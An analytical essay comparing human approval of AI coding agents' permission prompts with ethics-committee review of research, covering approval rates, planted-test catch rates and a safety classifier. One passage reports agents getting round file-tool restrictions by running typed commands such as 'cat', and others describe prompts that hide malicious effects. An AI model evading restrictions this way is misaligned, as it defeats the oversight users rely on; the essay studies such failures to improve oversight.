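A defender of the busy boards would say that minutes are the wrong measure, because the busiest boards need less time per study when they are better at the job. On this view, experienced members know where protocols usually go wrong and turn straight to that page, and office staff fix incomplete forms before any expert sees them.

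Some of this must be true. Bell and colleagues thought staff support and economies of scale probably explained much of the difference in effort. Only 4% of the members they surveyed thought heavy workload might be harming the quality of review, and opinions about how well boards protected participants were similar at high-volume and low-volume boards.

But the difference in experience was small. Chairs of high-volume boards had served on such boards for an average of 10.4 years, compared with 8.8 years for chairs of low-volume boards. A difference of less than two years is unlikely to explain why the busiest tenth spent a seventh as long discussing each application as the least busy tenth. In the attention model, experience lowers *τ*. For the reviewer with 91 items to match the reviewer with six, *τ* would have to fall from five minutes to about 20 seconds. Experts may be that much faster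 at spotting a missing phone number on a consent form, but they are less likely to be that much faster at noticing that a dose is too high for patients with weak kidneys.

The members' own confidence doesn't settle the matter either. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that board officials usually thought their boards were successful, and the reason they almost always gave was that few serious problems or complaints had reached them. That could also be true of a board that missed problems and never heard about them.

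Later work on costs had the same gap. *Research tries to get a handle on IRB costs and variability* describes a study in which members at high-volume institutions spent about a third less time on each protocol. Methods also varied widely between institutions, and a researcher quoted in the article said, "We don't know, of course, which ones are doing it correctly". Little had changed by 2023, when GAO reported that the responsible US agencies had not assessed how effectively boards protect people, partly because there were no validated measures. Faster boards may therefore review protocols just as well, or they may miss more, but neither has been shown.

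The objection is stronger for agent users in one respect, because a developer sees the same few commands hundreds of times and can accurately recognise `npm test` in under a second. That skill helps much less with a request that only looks familiar. A developer could read the ".tmp" deletion instantly and still not know whether it was safe. Checking that takes about as long on the thousandth prompt as on the first, unless the developer already knows the answer.

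## Perfunctory approval: saying yes without examining

A developer can competently approve `npm test` at a glance, because that command needs no further examination. But it is perfunctory to approve the ".tmp" deletion just as fast, without checking whether another program needs the files.

An approval can be perfunctory whether it is fast or slow, and whether it turns out to be right or wrong. Suppose no program needed the ".tmp" files. The developer was right to say yes, but the approval was still perfunctory because the developer would have said yes even if the files had mattered. Even a diligent person who reads every word of a request can approve it perfunctorily if the request leaves out what matters.

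Many requests deserve approval. The National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations* describes a survey, published in 1987, in which US political science departments reported that ethics committees had approved 159 of their studies unchanged, approved 22 after changes, and denied none. If those studies were mostly harmless interviews, careful and careless committees would have produced much the same record.

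A committee member who hasn't studied a protocol may defer to somebody who has and vote yes. This works if the other person looked for the same dangers. One reviewer told Lidz, Candilis and colleagues (2009), in *An Observational Descriptive Study of IRB Decision Making*, that when the National Institutes of Health had funded a study, "a lot of really good minds have already looked at this". The reviewer was talking about the science, and deferring to the funder's experts on that is reasonable, but their approval wouldn't show whether the consent form explains a risk such as fainting.

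Some committee members defer just because it's awkward to challenge a colleague. An interviewee in *From anonymity to “open doors”* described a new member who was appalled by a colleague's badly planned study but wouldn't approach him about it, so the committee "just kind of limped along with it". More reading time wouldn't have helped, because the member had already seen the study's problems.

### The last fifteen minutes of the meeting

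The HHS Office of Inspector General found that members of one US board had approved several annual reviews in the last 15 minutes of a two-and-a-half-hour meeting. They relied on earlier work by a main reviewer and the office staff. The inspectors called this "not at all uncommon".

Whether those approvals were perfunctory or merely deferential depends on what the main reviewer had done, which may not have been much. Many members thought annual reviews just repeated the initial review, unless a serious problem had already come to light. Some considered them a job for the staff and hardly looked at the reports before the meeting. GAO had also found that boards relied heavily on researchers' assessments of their own studies, so a board that deferred to its main reviewer could have been relying on the researcher's own judgment.

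Federal officials had already tried to fix this in 1995, when the office that oversaw the boards told them that follow-up review must be "substantive and meaningful". Boards began paying more attention to annual reviews, but mainly to the procedural requirements. Drug regulators who inspected the boards also focused on procedure, such as attendance, complete minutes and whether each annual review had taken place, so a board could satisfy them without anyone finding out how the participants were doing.

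The board reviewed 53 harm reports, 32 at one meeting and 21 at another, and none led to changes. The inspectors heard much the same from the other boards they contacted. A careful board might also have changed nothing. If one report in a hundred called for a change, a batch of 53 would contain no such report about 59% of the time. If one in twenty did, that would happen only about 7% of the time. The count therefore suggests that reports needing action were uncommon or that the board missed them, but we can't tell which from the count alone.

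Board officials compared reading the reports to looking for a needle in a haystack. Sponsors worried about liability sent in almost everything, with little analysis, and seldom mentioned how many patients were in the trial. Without that number, even a careful board member couldn't judge whether three cases of liver failure were alarming. They would be among 30 patients, but among 30,000 they might be chance. Reports rarely led to changes, and when they did, the board usually just reworded the risks in the consent form.

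Many members also didn't see checking up on colleagues as their job. One told the inspectors, "We are not watchdogs." The harm from that attitude is hard to estimate, but the same office's earlier inquiry into medical devices found a study that continued for six weeks after its board suspended it.

### What ten boards left undiscussed

Boards gave most of their meeting time to new applications, so perfunctory approval should be rare there if lack of time is its only cause. *How closely do institutional review boards follow the common rule?* (Lidz, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2012) provides the best evidence. The researchers recorded 20 meetings at ten leading US academic medical centres between 2006 and 2009, and read all 104 applications the boards discussed.

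The researchers used seven criteria from the Common Rule, the US regulation on research with people. For each application, they identified which criteria were relevant to the study and which of those the application hadn't adequately addressed. Then they checked the transcript to see whether the board had discussed each gap.

| Criterion | Reviews in which the board needed to discuss it | Reviews in which the board didn't |
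|---|---|---|
| Minimising risks | 82 | 17 (21%) |
| Weighing risks against benefits | 91 | 52 (57%) |
| Choosing participants fairly | 52 | 31 (60%) |
| Monitoring data for signs of harm | 59 | 32 (54%) |
| Privacy and confidentiality | 52 | 13 (25%) |
| Protecting vulnerable people | 55 | 7 (13%) |
| Informed consent | 104 (all reviews) | 2 (2%) |

Leaving informed consent aside, the boards passed over 152 of 391 gaps, or about two in five.

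This design accounts for the usual explanation for a quiet meeting, that the proposal was straightforward. A board's silence on a criterion didn't count against it if the application had already covered that criterion properly. The threshold for counting something as discussion also seems to have been low. Coders using the project's codebook, *Topic Codes for IRB Meetings*, were instructed to mark a passage as "risk/benefit" whenever speakers mentioned risks and benefits together. If the 2012 counts followed the same rule, even a passing remark would have counted as discussion.

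In Relias Media's *Recordings of IRB meetings show gaps in discussions*, Lidz suggested that boards often take the benefit of research for granted. Only 13 of the 104 applications contained an adequate comparison of risks and benefits, and the boards discussed the subject for only 39 of the other 91. He also said boards often didn't question applications that excluded all vulnerable people without explanation.

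*Are IRBs discussing the Common Rule?* records the audience's objections when the team presented early results at a conference. They said that ten boards was a small sample and that the researchers hadn't established why board members were silent. They also said that much of the work happens before the meeting, so a staff member might have settled a privacy question by phone.

That last objection is strong, since boards relied heavily on reviewers who had prepared beforehand. British members quoted in *Evidence from UK Research Ethics Committee members* also describe lead reviewers and chairs steering the conversation. Lidz answered that the committee itself needs to assess these things. He may be right about what the rules require, but that doesn't mean nobody had checked. So the 57% probably overstates how often nobody weighed the risks and benefits. But a board that mentioned them once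 may not have weighed them either.

The boards did, however, ask questions about consent or request changes to it for 88% of the protocols. Relias Media's *Do IRB meetings follow the Common Rule?* quotes a board member who recognised the pattern on hearing the results and complained of "fussing about the wording of the consent form". Yet in the project's early findings, Lidz and colleagues had reported that boards spent less time than expected on consent wording and more on reducing risks. Both can be true if consent came up at almost every review without taking up most of the meeting.

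Lidz also found the boards' discussions thoughtful and serious. The boards examined some dangers properly but not others, so a single approval can be careful in one respect and perfunctory in another. Similarly, a developer approving an agent's command might check that it leaves the production database alone but not whether it sends code to an outside server.

### How little an approval rate proves

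Anthropic reported in August 2026 that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having put the figure at 93% earlier that year. The company accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but argues that such a high rate suggests many people are approving by reflex.

They may well be, but the rate doesn't show it. Suppose one request in a thousand is dangerous. A perfect reviewer, who refuses every dangerous request and nothing else, approves 99.9%. Real users refuse about thirty times as many requests as that. Here are three imaginary reviewers who each approve 97% of 100,000 prompts, 100 of which are dangerous:

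| Reviewer | Dangerous prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches every danger, and also refuses commands she dislikes | 100 | 2,900 | 100% |
| Refuses at random | 3 | 2,997 | 3% |
| Refuses only commands she dislikes, all of them harmless | 0 | 3,000 | 0% |

An approval rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate:

catch rate ≤ share of requests refused / share of requests that are dangerous

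How alarming Anthropic's 3% refusal rate is depends on how many prompts are dangerous. If 10% were dangerous, people who refuse only 3% of prompts could catch at most 30% of the dangerous ones. If 3% or fewer are dangerous, which is more likely because most prompts are for things like running tests, people could be catching all of them. The evidence of inattention comes instead from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, which measured the catch rate directly.

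### What the rejected plans add

The same users reject 39% of plans, so the 97% approval rate can't be explained by people saying yes to whatever Claude Code shows them. Anthropic interprets the contrast as a sign that users scrutinise plans more.

There's another explanation, though, because a plan bundles many choices together. Suppose a developer objects to any single choice 3% of the time, exactly as often as she refuses a command, and rejects the plan if she objects to anything in it. Then the chance that she rejects a plan containing *n* independent choices is

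1 − 0.97ⁿ

With 16 choices, that comes to 39%. A plan to split up a login system could easily contain 16 choices about files, names, libraries and tests. So people might examine each choice in a plan no more closely than they examine a command and still produce both of Anthropic's numbers. The choices in a real plan aren't independent, but the example shows how much of the gap the number of choices alone could explain.

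Rejecting a plan is also less disruptive than refusing a command, because the agent hasn't changed any code yet. A developer who rejects a plan as a matter of taste has read it, but may not have noticed that one step deletes the old user records. The ethics boards that Lidz recorded behaved a little like this. They said a lot about consent but often nothing about whether the study was worth its risks.

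To support Anthropic's reading, someone would have to collect people's reasons for rejecting plans. If, for many rejected plans, the developer cited a step that would have destroyed or exposed something, then plans do get a safety review that prompts don't. If the reasons are mostly about design, the 39% shows that people care what gets built.

### Prompts that show the command and not its effect

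Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of coding agents misusing files. The reports cover 13 products and come mostly from the public issue trackers where programmers post bugs. Of these, 158 involve confirmed harm, such as a wiped drive, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a weakness that had not yet caused harm. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its labels.

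They judged that user review contributed to the problem in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let actions run without asking, often by choosing a setting that switches prompts off. That isn't perfunctory approval of a request, because nobody saw one. In 31 reports, the trouble was a prompt that displayed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. (A few reports fall into both groups.)

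One of their examples is `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step. It runs whatever instructions the file `setup.py` contains, and the prompt doesn't display them. Another is `cargo build`, which compiles a program. If the project depends on a malicious package, the command can read the user's login keys and change her settings. To find a reason to refuse, she would have to open the script or the package and read it. Few people will do that for a command they see every day.

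The boards had the same problem with harm reports, which were accurate but lacked the one fact reviewers needed to judge them. Telling people to pay more attention won't help much in either case. Zhong and colleagues propose holding an agent's file changes in a separate layer and showing the user what actually changed before she accepts it.

We can't tell from the reports how common any of this is, because people post about disasters and rarely about prompts that turned out fine. Reporting also favours harm that people notice. Where the reports showed whether and when users noticed the damage, 83% noticed immediately, 10% realised later, and 8% remained unaware. The last figure is surely too low, since it includes only cases that security researchers happened to uncover. Noticing quickly didn't always help much. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user couldn't fully undo the harm.

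### Committees change studies more than they refuse them

A defender of ethics committees would object that counting refusals misses most of what committees do. Committee review usually leads to changes in the study, and the National Academies summarise several surveys that support this.

In 1969, 34% of the biomedical boards in one survey had never modified or rejected a project. By the mid-1970s boards had become more active. Bradford Gray and two co-authors studied 61 institutions and found that boards modified or requested more information about half of all projects, and approved 44% as they stood. A study published in 1984 covered one year of decisions by a teaching hospital's board. The board approved 47 of 168 new protocols without comment and 108 with comments, and sent back 13. It later approved nine of those 13, the applicants dropped the other four, and the board formally refused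 none.

The board's final approval rate was 97.6%, almost exactly the rate at which Claude Code users approve prompts, but the board commented on nearly three quarters of what it read.

However, a board's comments don't necessarily protect participants. Gray's team compared consent forms before and after the boards had changed them and found no significant improvement in readability or completeness. Almost all the board members and researchers they asked agreed that review had protected participants at least to some extent. But changing proposals evidently left some serious problems in place. In the 1990s, a presidential committee rated 125 studies that federal agencies had approved and funded, two thirds of them involving radiation. It gave 14% of the studies one of the two worst scores on a five-point scale of ethical concern, and all of those carried more than minimal risk.

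Committees may also lead researchers to write safer protocols, because the researchers know a review is coming. This benefit would not appear in a committee's records, since researchers would never submit the more dangerous versions, and it would raise the approval rate.

The idea that researchers learn from review is plausible, but the evidence is thin. In Gray's survey, 69% of biomedical researchers thought review had improved the quality of research at their institution at least to some extent, but that is an opinion about a rather vague benefit. Many boards told the HHS Office of Inspector General that they spent a lot of time on flawed applications that had to go back for correction. If researchers learn from review, consent should be the best-prepared part of an application, since boards nearly always discuss it. Yet the boards in the 2012 study still had questions or changes for 88%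 of protocols. Either the applicants hadn't learned much or the boards could find something to change even in well-prepared applications.

### Does this defence work for prompts?

It works fairly well for plans, because a developer can send one back for changes and the 39% may include a lot of useful revision.

That defence works much less well for permission prompts. A developer who wants a different command normally has to refuse the one on the screen and explain why, so most requested changes count as refusals. Apart from advice attached to an approval, developers therefore change at most about 3% of the commands they see, while Gray's boards changed or queried half of their projects. Much of that difference is no cause for concern, because there's little to improve in a command like `npm test`. But nobody can defend the 97% approval rate by pointing to a large amount of hidden revision,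 as the hospital board could.

Agents do respond to refusals. When the classifier in auto mode blocks an action, Claude Code tells the agent why and instructs it to find a safer path and not to work around the block. According to Anthropic, the agent usually finds one. A human refusal with a comment can work the same way. But here the agent is reacting to a refusal, whereas the claim about researchers was that they prepare better in advance. An agent whose user almost never refuses also gets few explanations to learn from.

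Some agents also adapt to restrictions by working around them. In 77 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, restrictions on an agent's built-in file tools failed because the agent could get the same result with a typed command. For example, an agent that can't open a file with its reading tool can print the contents with `cat`. The user may then be asked to approve the workaround in a prompt that looks ordinary.

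## Planted tests: how often reviewers catch a dangerous request

A planted test can show whether reviewers refuse the right requests, which an approval rate can't. Testers submit requests that they know should be refused. If they submit enough of them, the share that reviewers refuse is an estimate of the reviewers' catch rate.

Coast IRB, a company in Colorado Springs that reviewed research for a fee, left evidence of both kinds. In March 2009 a committee of Congress questioned its chief executive, Daniel Dueber. The transcript, the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Institutional Review Boards That Oversee Experimental Human Testing for Profit* (2012), includes a congressman's summary of five years of the company's voting records. The board had approved all 356 studies on the list, and all but one of its members' 2,492 votes were in favour. Dueber answered that Coast had approved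 more studies than that and would send a complete list.

Those numbers alone don't convict Coast. It was in front of Congress because of one particular study, which was a fake.

### A litre of gel and three commercial boards

Kutz explained in *Human Subjects Research* (2009) that GAO's investigators had invented a medical device company, a doctor and a gel called Adhesiabloc, which was supposed to help women heal after abdominal surgery. Somebody other than the surgeon would put a litre of the gel into the patient's abdomen at the end of the operation. The application described an ingredient that made up 2.5% of the litre but didn't identify the other 97.5%. It referred to animal studies but included no results. The gel also matched several examples of "significant risk" devices in guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

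The investigators looked online for commercial boards and picked three whose initial paperwork seemed light. They dealt with all three by e-mail or fax.

Two boards turned the study down. At one, the manager worried that the gel could cause infection or even sepsis, an employee called the protocol "junk", and the board asked to see the animal results. The other board voted unanimously against the study. One of its members, who said he had reviewed protocols there for 15 years, called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board" and told GAO that nothing in the application showed the gel was safe to put inside a person.

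Coast approved the study by seven votes to none, after asking only that the consent form be in language a ten-year-old could read. Its minutes describe the gel as "probably very safe" and record that no risk assessment was necessary because the FDA had already cleared the product for sale. The FDA had not cleared it, and a search of the agency's public database would have turned up no clearance.

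The doctor who reviewed the study for Coast had wondered whether the FDA clearance was real. But he e-mailed the other members that a lack of clearance "won't affect my recommendation", according to the hearing's chairman. The board's chair told congressional staff that she had relied on his recommendation and voted without reading the full protocol. Busy boards save time by letting one member do the reading, and in this case the seven votes depended on that member's opinion.

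None of the three boards questioned the doctor's fake CV or medical licence. The licence was dated 1990, though Virginia, the state named on it, makes doctors renew every two years. So the two boards that spotted a dangerous study still missed an obvious forgery. A catch rate applies only to the kind of fault tested, because a board that is good at catching one kind can be very bad at catching another.

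GAO also tested the health department by registering a made-up ethics board whose president was a three-legged dog. The department accepted that board as the reviewer for the made-up device company. It had three employees handling about 600 such forms a month. Officials told Kutz they checked whether the forms were complete, but not whether they were true.

### "Extensive fraud"

Dueber told Congress that GAO had "perpetrated an extensive fraud" against his company, Coast IRB. He said the investigators had broken the law by forging a licence and inventing an FDA clearance number. He also said that no real sponsor had ever deceived Coast, and that the regulations didn't require the checks that would have exposed the deception. The company added in a press statement, which Applied Clinical Trials published as *Coast IRB Tells Congressional Committee Sting Operation Was Illegal and Harmful*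 (2009), that no patient in a trial it reviewed had ever suffered serious physical harm. By then, Coast had changed its procedures to check licences and clearances.

He also maintained that the gel was safe. He had a toxicologist's report to that effect, written the day before the hearing, but he couldn't tell the committee what most of the litre contained.

The deception explains part of the failure. Kutz testified that the investigators had given the false clearance to one board, which must have been Coast, so Coast apparently had a reassurance that the other two didn't. That makes the boards harder to compare. But the forged papers didn't hide the missing ingredients or the missing animal results, and the reviewer's e-mail suggests that knowing the clearance was false wouldn't have changed the vote.

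An FDA official defended the system better by pointing out that a real device of this kind would also have needed the FDA's permission before a trial could start, so Coast wasn't the only barrier. The chairman replied that a sponsor with a fake clearance number was hardly likely to ask for that permission.

### What three boards can and can't tell us

Dueber asked, "Why not select 40 or 50 of them?" He was right to ask, because two refusals out of three are compatible with a true catch rate anywhere between about 9% and 99%. The test was also biased in both directions. GAO chose boards with light paperwork, which were probably more likely than a typical board to miss a dangerous study. But the study it sent them was exceptionally bad, so it was easier to catch than an ordinary flawed one.

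People in the field disagreed about how typical Coast was. Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting* quotes the head of another commercial board, whose company was taking over some of Coast's studies. He blamed "one bad apple". Marjorie Speers, who ran the main accrediting body for ethics committees, disagreed. She had read hundreds of accreditation applications and found that many boards didn't know what a plan for monitoring patient safety should contain. The fake study had no such plan, and she thought some hospital boards would have approved it too. But the medical director of a rival board told Katsnelson, in *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*, that it was "completely ridiculous" for Coast to have missed the problems.

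The FDA concluded that Coast had broken several rules, and in April 2009 the company announced that it would close. The test showed that a board could unanimously approve a study that two other boards found alarming. Finding out how often boards do this would take far more than three applications, and each fake application takes up hours of experts' time.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

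Planting a bad permission prompt is much easier, and Anthropic has done it on a large scale. For an experiment it published in August 2026, the company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding tasks with Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the command did no damage.

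The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and would have allowed six that testers refused. Testers refused 143 commands in total, so they and the classifier both caught the other 137, which leaves 110 that neither caught.

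| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command ran only when both the tester and the classifier let it through, they would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the classifier alone. Adding a person to the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

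Testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. If they had caught these at their overall rate of one in seven, they would have refused about 16. They seem to have had difficulty with the same commands as the classifier. This matters because the usual argument for a second reviewer is that the second will notice different things.

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, and all 10,000 go to review.

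| Reviewer | Dangerous actions caught | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Person, at the average rate (13.6%) | 1.4 | 8.6 |
| Person early in a session (about 17%) | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Person after 50 or more prompts (about 5%) | 0.5 | 9.5 |
| Classifier (89.0%) | 8.9 | 1.1 |
| Classifier and person together (89.6%) | 9.0 | 1.0 |

Even the classifier isn't safe enough to leave unmonitored. If its misses were independent, there would be about a 69% chance that at least one of the ten dangerous actions got through.

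Anthropic's figures for the experiment also leave out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones but be useless, so a complete test needs both dangerous commands and harmless ones that look suspicious.

### Would people do better with their own code?

The testers weren't working on their own projects, which is probably the best reason to doubt that 13.6% applies to working developers. A developer who could lose a month's work might read requests more carefully than someone paid to complete a session in a test environment.

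*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers who use coding agents, makes it hard to assume that a personal stake would fix the problem. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. These developers evidently cared about their projects, but they gave much less care to approval prompts than to code. Those who knew about security or privacy incidents were no more careful when approving actions. The answers are self-reports, and approving harmless commands quickly can be sensible, so the survey doesn't show how often developers with something to lose would catch a dangerous request.

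The testers' skill is uncertain too. Anthropic calls them "professional testers" in its article but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, which is reproduced in Simon Willison's post on the results. Someone who rarely uses a command line might not recognise a destructive command. In that case, the low rate would partly reflect a lack of expertise, which more attention wouldn't have fixed.

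### An artificial test could err either way

The catch rate in real work could be even lower than 13.6%. People usually try harder when they know they are being evaluated, so the testers may have been more careful than usual. The planted commands were also "clearly dangerous". Many dangerous commands in real work are less obvious because a prompt typically shows the command but not what it will do to the user's files, as Zhong and colleagues found.

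Other parts of the set-up, however, tend to lower the catch rate. The vendor swapped in the dangerous text without changing anything else, and testers in a practice environment may have assumed that nothing in it could do harm. On a real project, a developer might also notice that a command has nothing to do with the task.

Results from other kinds of supervision are mixed. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, they were less likely to fall for the tricks when supervising the agent, often because they stopped it as soon as it did something unexpected. So people can supervise an agent usefully, at least when they watch it act on a page they understand. But participants also focused on the agent's path and paid less attention to the rest of the page.

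In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained defects that caused no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but they didn't run the check that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence stayed about the same from task to task, although the share of defects they found varied a lot. A reviewer who works hard and feels sure can still miss the danger, which is another reason to measure the catch rate directly.

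Each tester in Anthropic's experiment saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% catch rate could mean that everyone notices about one danger in seven, or that one person in seven notices nearly all of them and the others notice none. In the second case, a company could greatly improve its reviews by finding the careful people and giving them the risky decisions. Giving each tester several planted commands would distinguish between the two possibilities.

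### Did the testers get tired?

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. The obvious explanation is that people get tired, which fits the prediction about attention.

But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Someone who clicks through without reading gets to the fiftieth prompt sooner, and a careful tester may never get there. Suppose that careful testers catch 30% of dangerous commands and hasty ones catch 4%, and that nobody changes during the session. If half of the people tested early are careful, the early catch rate is 17%. If only one in 25 of those tested after the fiftieth prompt is careful, the rate falls to about 5% without anyone getting tired.

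Anthropic doesn't report how many testers were in each group or how the vendor chose when to plant the command, so its figures are consistent with either explanation. Interviews by Salerno and colleagues support fatigue or habit, because practitioners described becoming less careful over time and clicking through prompts they had seen before. But the interviews don't show that individuals lose two thirds of their catch rate in one session. A better experiment would give everyone the same number of prompts and plant the dangerous ones at random positions.

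### The company sells the product that won

Anthropic published the experiment in the article announcing that auto mode would be the default for most of its paying users. It had stopped charging many of them for the classifier's extra computation, so it wasn't selling the check itself. But Anthropic also advertises in the article that teams using auto mode get more work done, and it benefits when people let its agents run for longer.

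A company with a stake in the result can get a favourable one without falsifying anything, by choosing commands that its classifier handles well or tasks that keep people busy. Willison accepted that auto mode was better than asking people to approve everything, but pointed out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. He also wanted more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resisting attacks.

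However, the testers would have had to refuse more than six times as many commands as they did to match the classifier. A biased choice of commands could plausibly explain some of that gap, but only an extreme bias could explain all of it. The size of the gap on real projects is much less certain than its direction.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Such reviews would do little good if people caught only 13.6% of the dangerous changes. The recommendation makes sense only if people examine a few important changes much more closely than they examined the prompts in the experiment, and the experiment didn't test whether they would.

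### People who write the rules and then approve the exceptions

An independent study from the same month used different people, different tasks and no coding. Yan recruited US residents through an online testing service, excluded anyone who worked in software, and analysed the results of 113 participants. (Yan had no access to an ethics committee, so the study went ahead without a formal ethics review.)

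Each participant supervised a simulated assistant through one day of e-mail, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, each in a prompt that described the action in plain language and gave the amount, recipient or data involved. Eleven were needed for the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass, reading private messages, or permanently deleting an old timesheet.

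Participants worked under one of three designs. In the first, they approved or refused every action. In the second, a model let eight routine actions through and referred the other ten to the participant. In the third, participants first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things, and reading private information. Actions outside those categories ran automatically.

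| Design | Participants | Prompts per person | Unwanted actions approved when shown | Unwanted actions blocked overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person decides everything | 34 | 18.0 | 96 of 238 (40.3%) | 60% |
| Model refers some actions to the person | 44 | 10.0 | 142 of 308 (46.1%) | 54% |
| Person writes rules first | 35 | 10.9 | 133 of 199 (66.8%) | 40% |

People who wrote their own rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions. After statistical adjustment, their rate was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who decided everything (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It was also 14.5 points lower than that of the group with the model, though that difference was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

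The rules themselves let few unwanted actions through. Participants wrote 140 rules and chose "ask" for 114, so most decisions came back to them as prompts. Of the 245 unwanted actions in this group, "never" rules blocked 31 and "allow" rules let 15 through. The remaining 199 went to the participants, who approved 133, bringing the total that ran to 148.

Comparing the approval rates is a little unfair, because people who chose "never" didn't see those prompts, and they might have been the most likely to refuse. But even if every action blocked by a "never" rule counts as a refusal, 60% of the unwanted actions still ran in the rules group, against 40% in the group that decided everything. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group late in the study, which weakened the random assignment, but the result was similar without them. It is unknown why people who had written rules approved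 more.

In the middle row of the table, the model referred all seven unwanted actions to the participants, who then approved 46% of them. Showing people ten prompts instead of 18 didn't make them stricter, which may be because 18 prompts are too few to tire anybody.

Some of these approvals weren't mistakes. A person may be glad to have $12 travel insurance that she didn't request, and nearly everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight. Other approvals are harder to explain as a change in preference. When asked about similar actions before the task, some participants had said that an assistant should never do them. Under the rules design, these participants later saw prompts for 56 actions of the kinds they had ruled out, and they approved 24.

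Participants in Yan's study who decided every request refused about 60% of the unwanted actions, more than four times the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. Yan's prompts were easier to understand, and the sessions were short. Seven of the 18 requests were for unwanted actions, so participants soon had reason to expect trouble, as a member of an English committee does when opening a new application. A developer who sees one dangerous command in a long afternoon has no such reason to expect it. Testing Yan's plain descriptions in a long session with a single bad request would show how much of the difference comes from wording and how much from rarity.

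## Inconsistency: different reviewers, different answers

A catch rate is an average, so it can hide large differences between reviewers. If two committees would give the same study opposite answers, whether it is approved depends partly on which one reviews it.

Some differences between reviewers are justified. Two developers might each be asked to approve deleting every ".tmp" file in their project. One refuses because another program keeps half-finished work in those files, and the other approves because hers are leftovers. Both are right because the facts differ. If their projects were identical, one of them would be wrong.

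People can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. If one developer refuses because of the half-finished work, and the other because she refuses anything containing the word "delete", they will disagree about a later request to delete a folder that nobody needs.

Comparisons of ethics committees often mix these differences together. In many countries a committee at each hospital has to review the same study, and a hospital without an intensive care unit can reasonably refuse a trial that a better-equipped hospital accepts. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A systematic review of the empirical literature evaluating IRBs*, found 16 comparisons of how US boards handled research at several sites. They concluded that boards differ in how they apply the federal rules, what they decide and how long they take. Local facts could explain some of this variation, but probably not all. *A Scoping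 Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (2015) counted 61 papers on variation between committees, and noted several studies in which boards interpreted the same guidelines differently.

### Three flawed protocols and 22 boards

For *Inconsistency and Institutional Review Boards* (1982), Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz sent the same three protocols to 32 boards at major US universities with medical colleges, and 22 boards reviewed them. Every protocol had serious ethical problems, a flawed scientific design and an incomplete consent form, so a careful board had good reasons to refuse all three.

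The National Academies report that the boards' judgments varied and that a substantial number approved the flawed designs. The original paper's abstract is more favorable to the boards, emphasizing that they mostly withheld approval but applied their standards inconsistently. The boards seemed to agree more about consent, since most objected to the forms, but they didn't consistently find the same deficiencies. If a researcher corrected only the deficiencies one board listed, another board might still have sent the form back.

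The chair of one participating board objected to the study's conclusions and didn't accept that boards needed more regulation to make them consistent, or that judging scientific design was part of their job. If boards disagree about what their job is, one may pass a badly designed study that another refuses, even if both notice the same flaw.

### A trial for premature babies, sent to twelve committees

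The best English experiment used a real trial. Premature babies often need blood transfusions, and doctors disagree about whether to stop milk feeds during them. Some worry that feeding then causes necrotising enterocolitis, a gut disease that kills about a third of the babies who get it. Others think stopping feeds is more dangerous. The trial would randomly assign about 4,500 babies to one of the two practices, both already used in British hospitals.

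In *Research ethics committee decision-making in relation to an efficient neonatal trial*, Gale, Hyde and Modi (2016) sent the same application to twelve committees. The Health Research Authority helped to arrange this, but committee members didn't know that other committees had the same application. The researchers also standardised their written replies so that every committee had the same information.

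The researchers were testing four features meant to make large trials more efficient, and they hypothesised that committees would accept them and decide consistently. The committees were divided over one feature, opt-out consent, in which hospital staff would tell parents about the trial and enrol their baby unless the parents objected. When a committee challenged this feature, the researchers defended it and wouldn't remove it.

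Nine committees eventually approved the trial, and three refused it because of the opt-out consent. Their objections differed. One accepted that opt-out consent could be justified in some studies but not in this one. Another reasoned that staff should ask parents for permission because they had the opportunity. The third didn't recognise the concept and called it "recruitment without consent".

The committees that approved the trial also differed. Some raised no concern about the opt-out. One wanted parents to have a card proving that their baby was in the trial and explaining how to withdraw. Another first said that opting out "does not seem to be ethical", then approved the trial after the researchers sent more evidence. The split might have been eight to four if the researchers' reply had been less persuasive.

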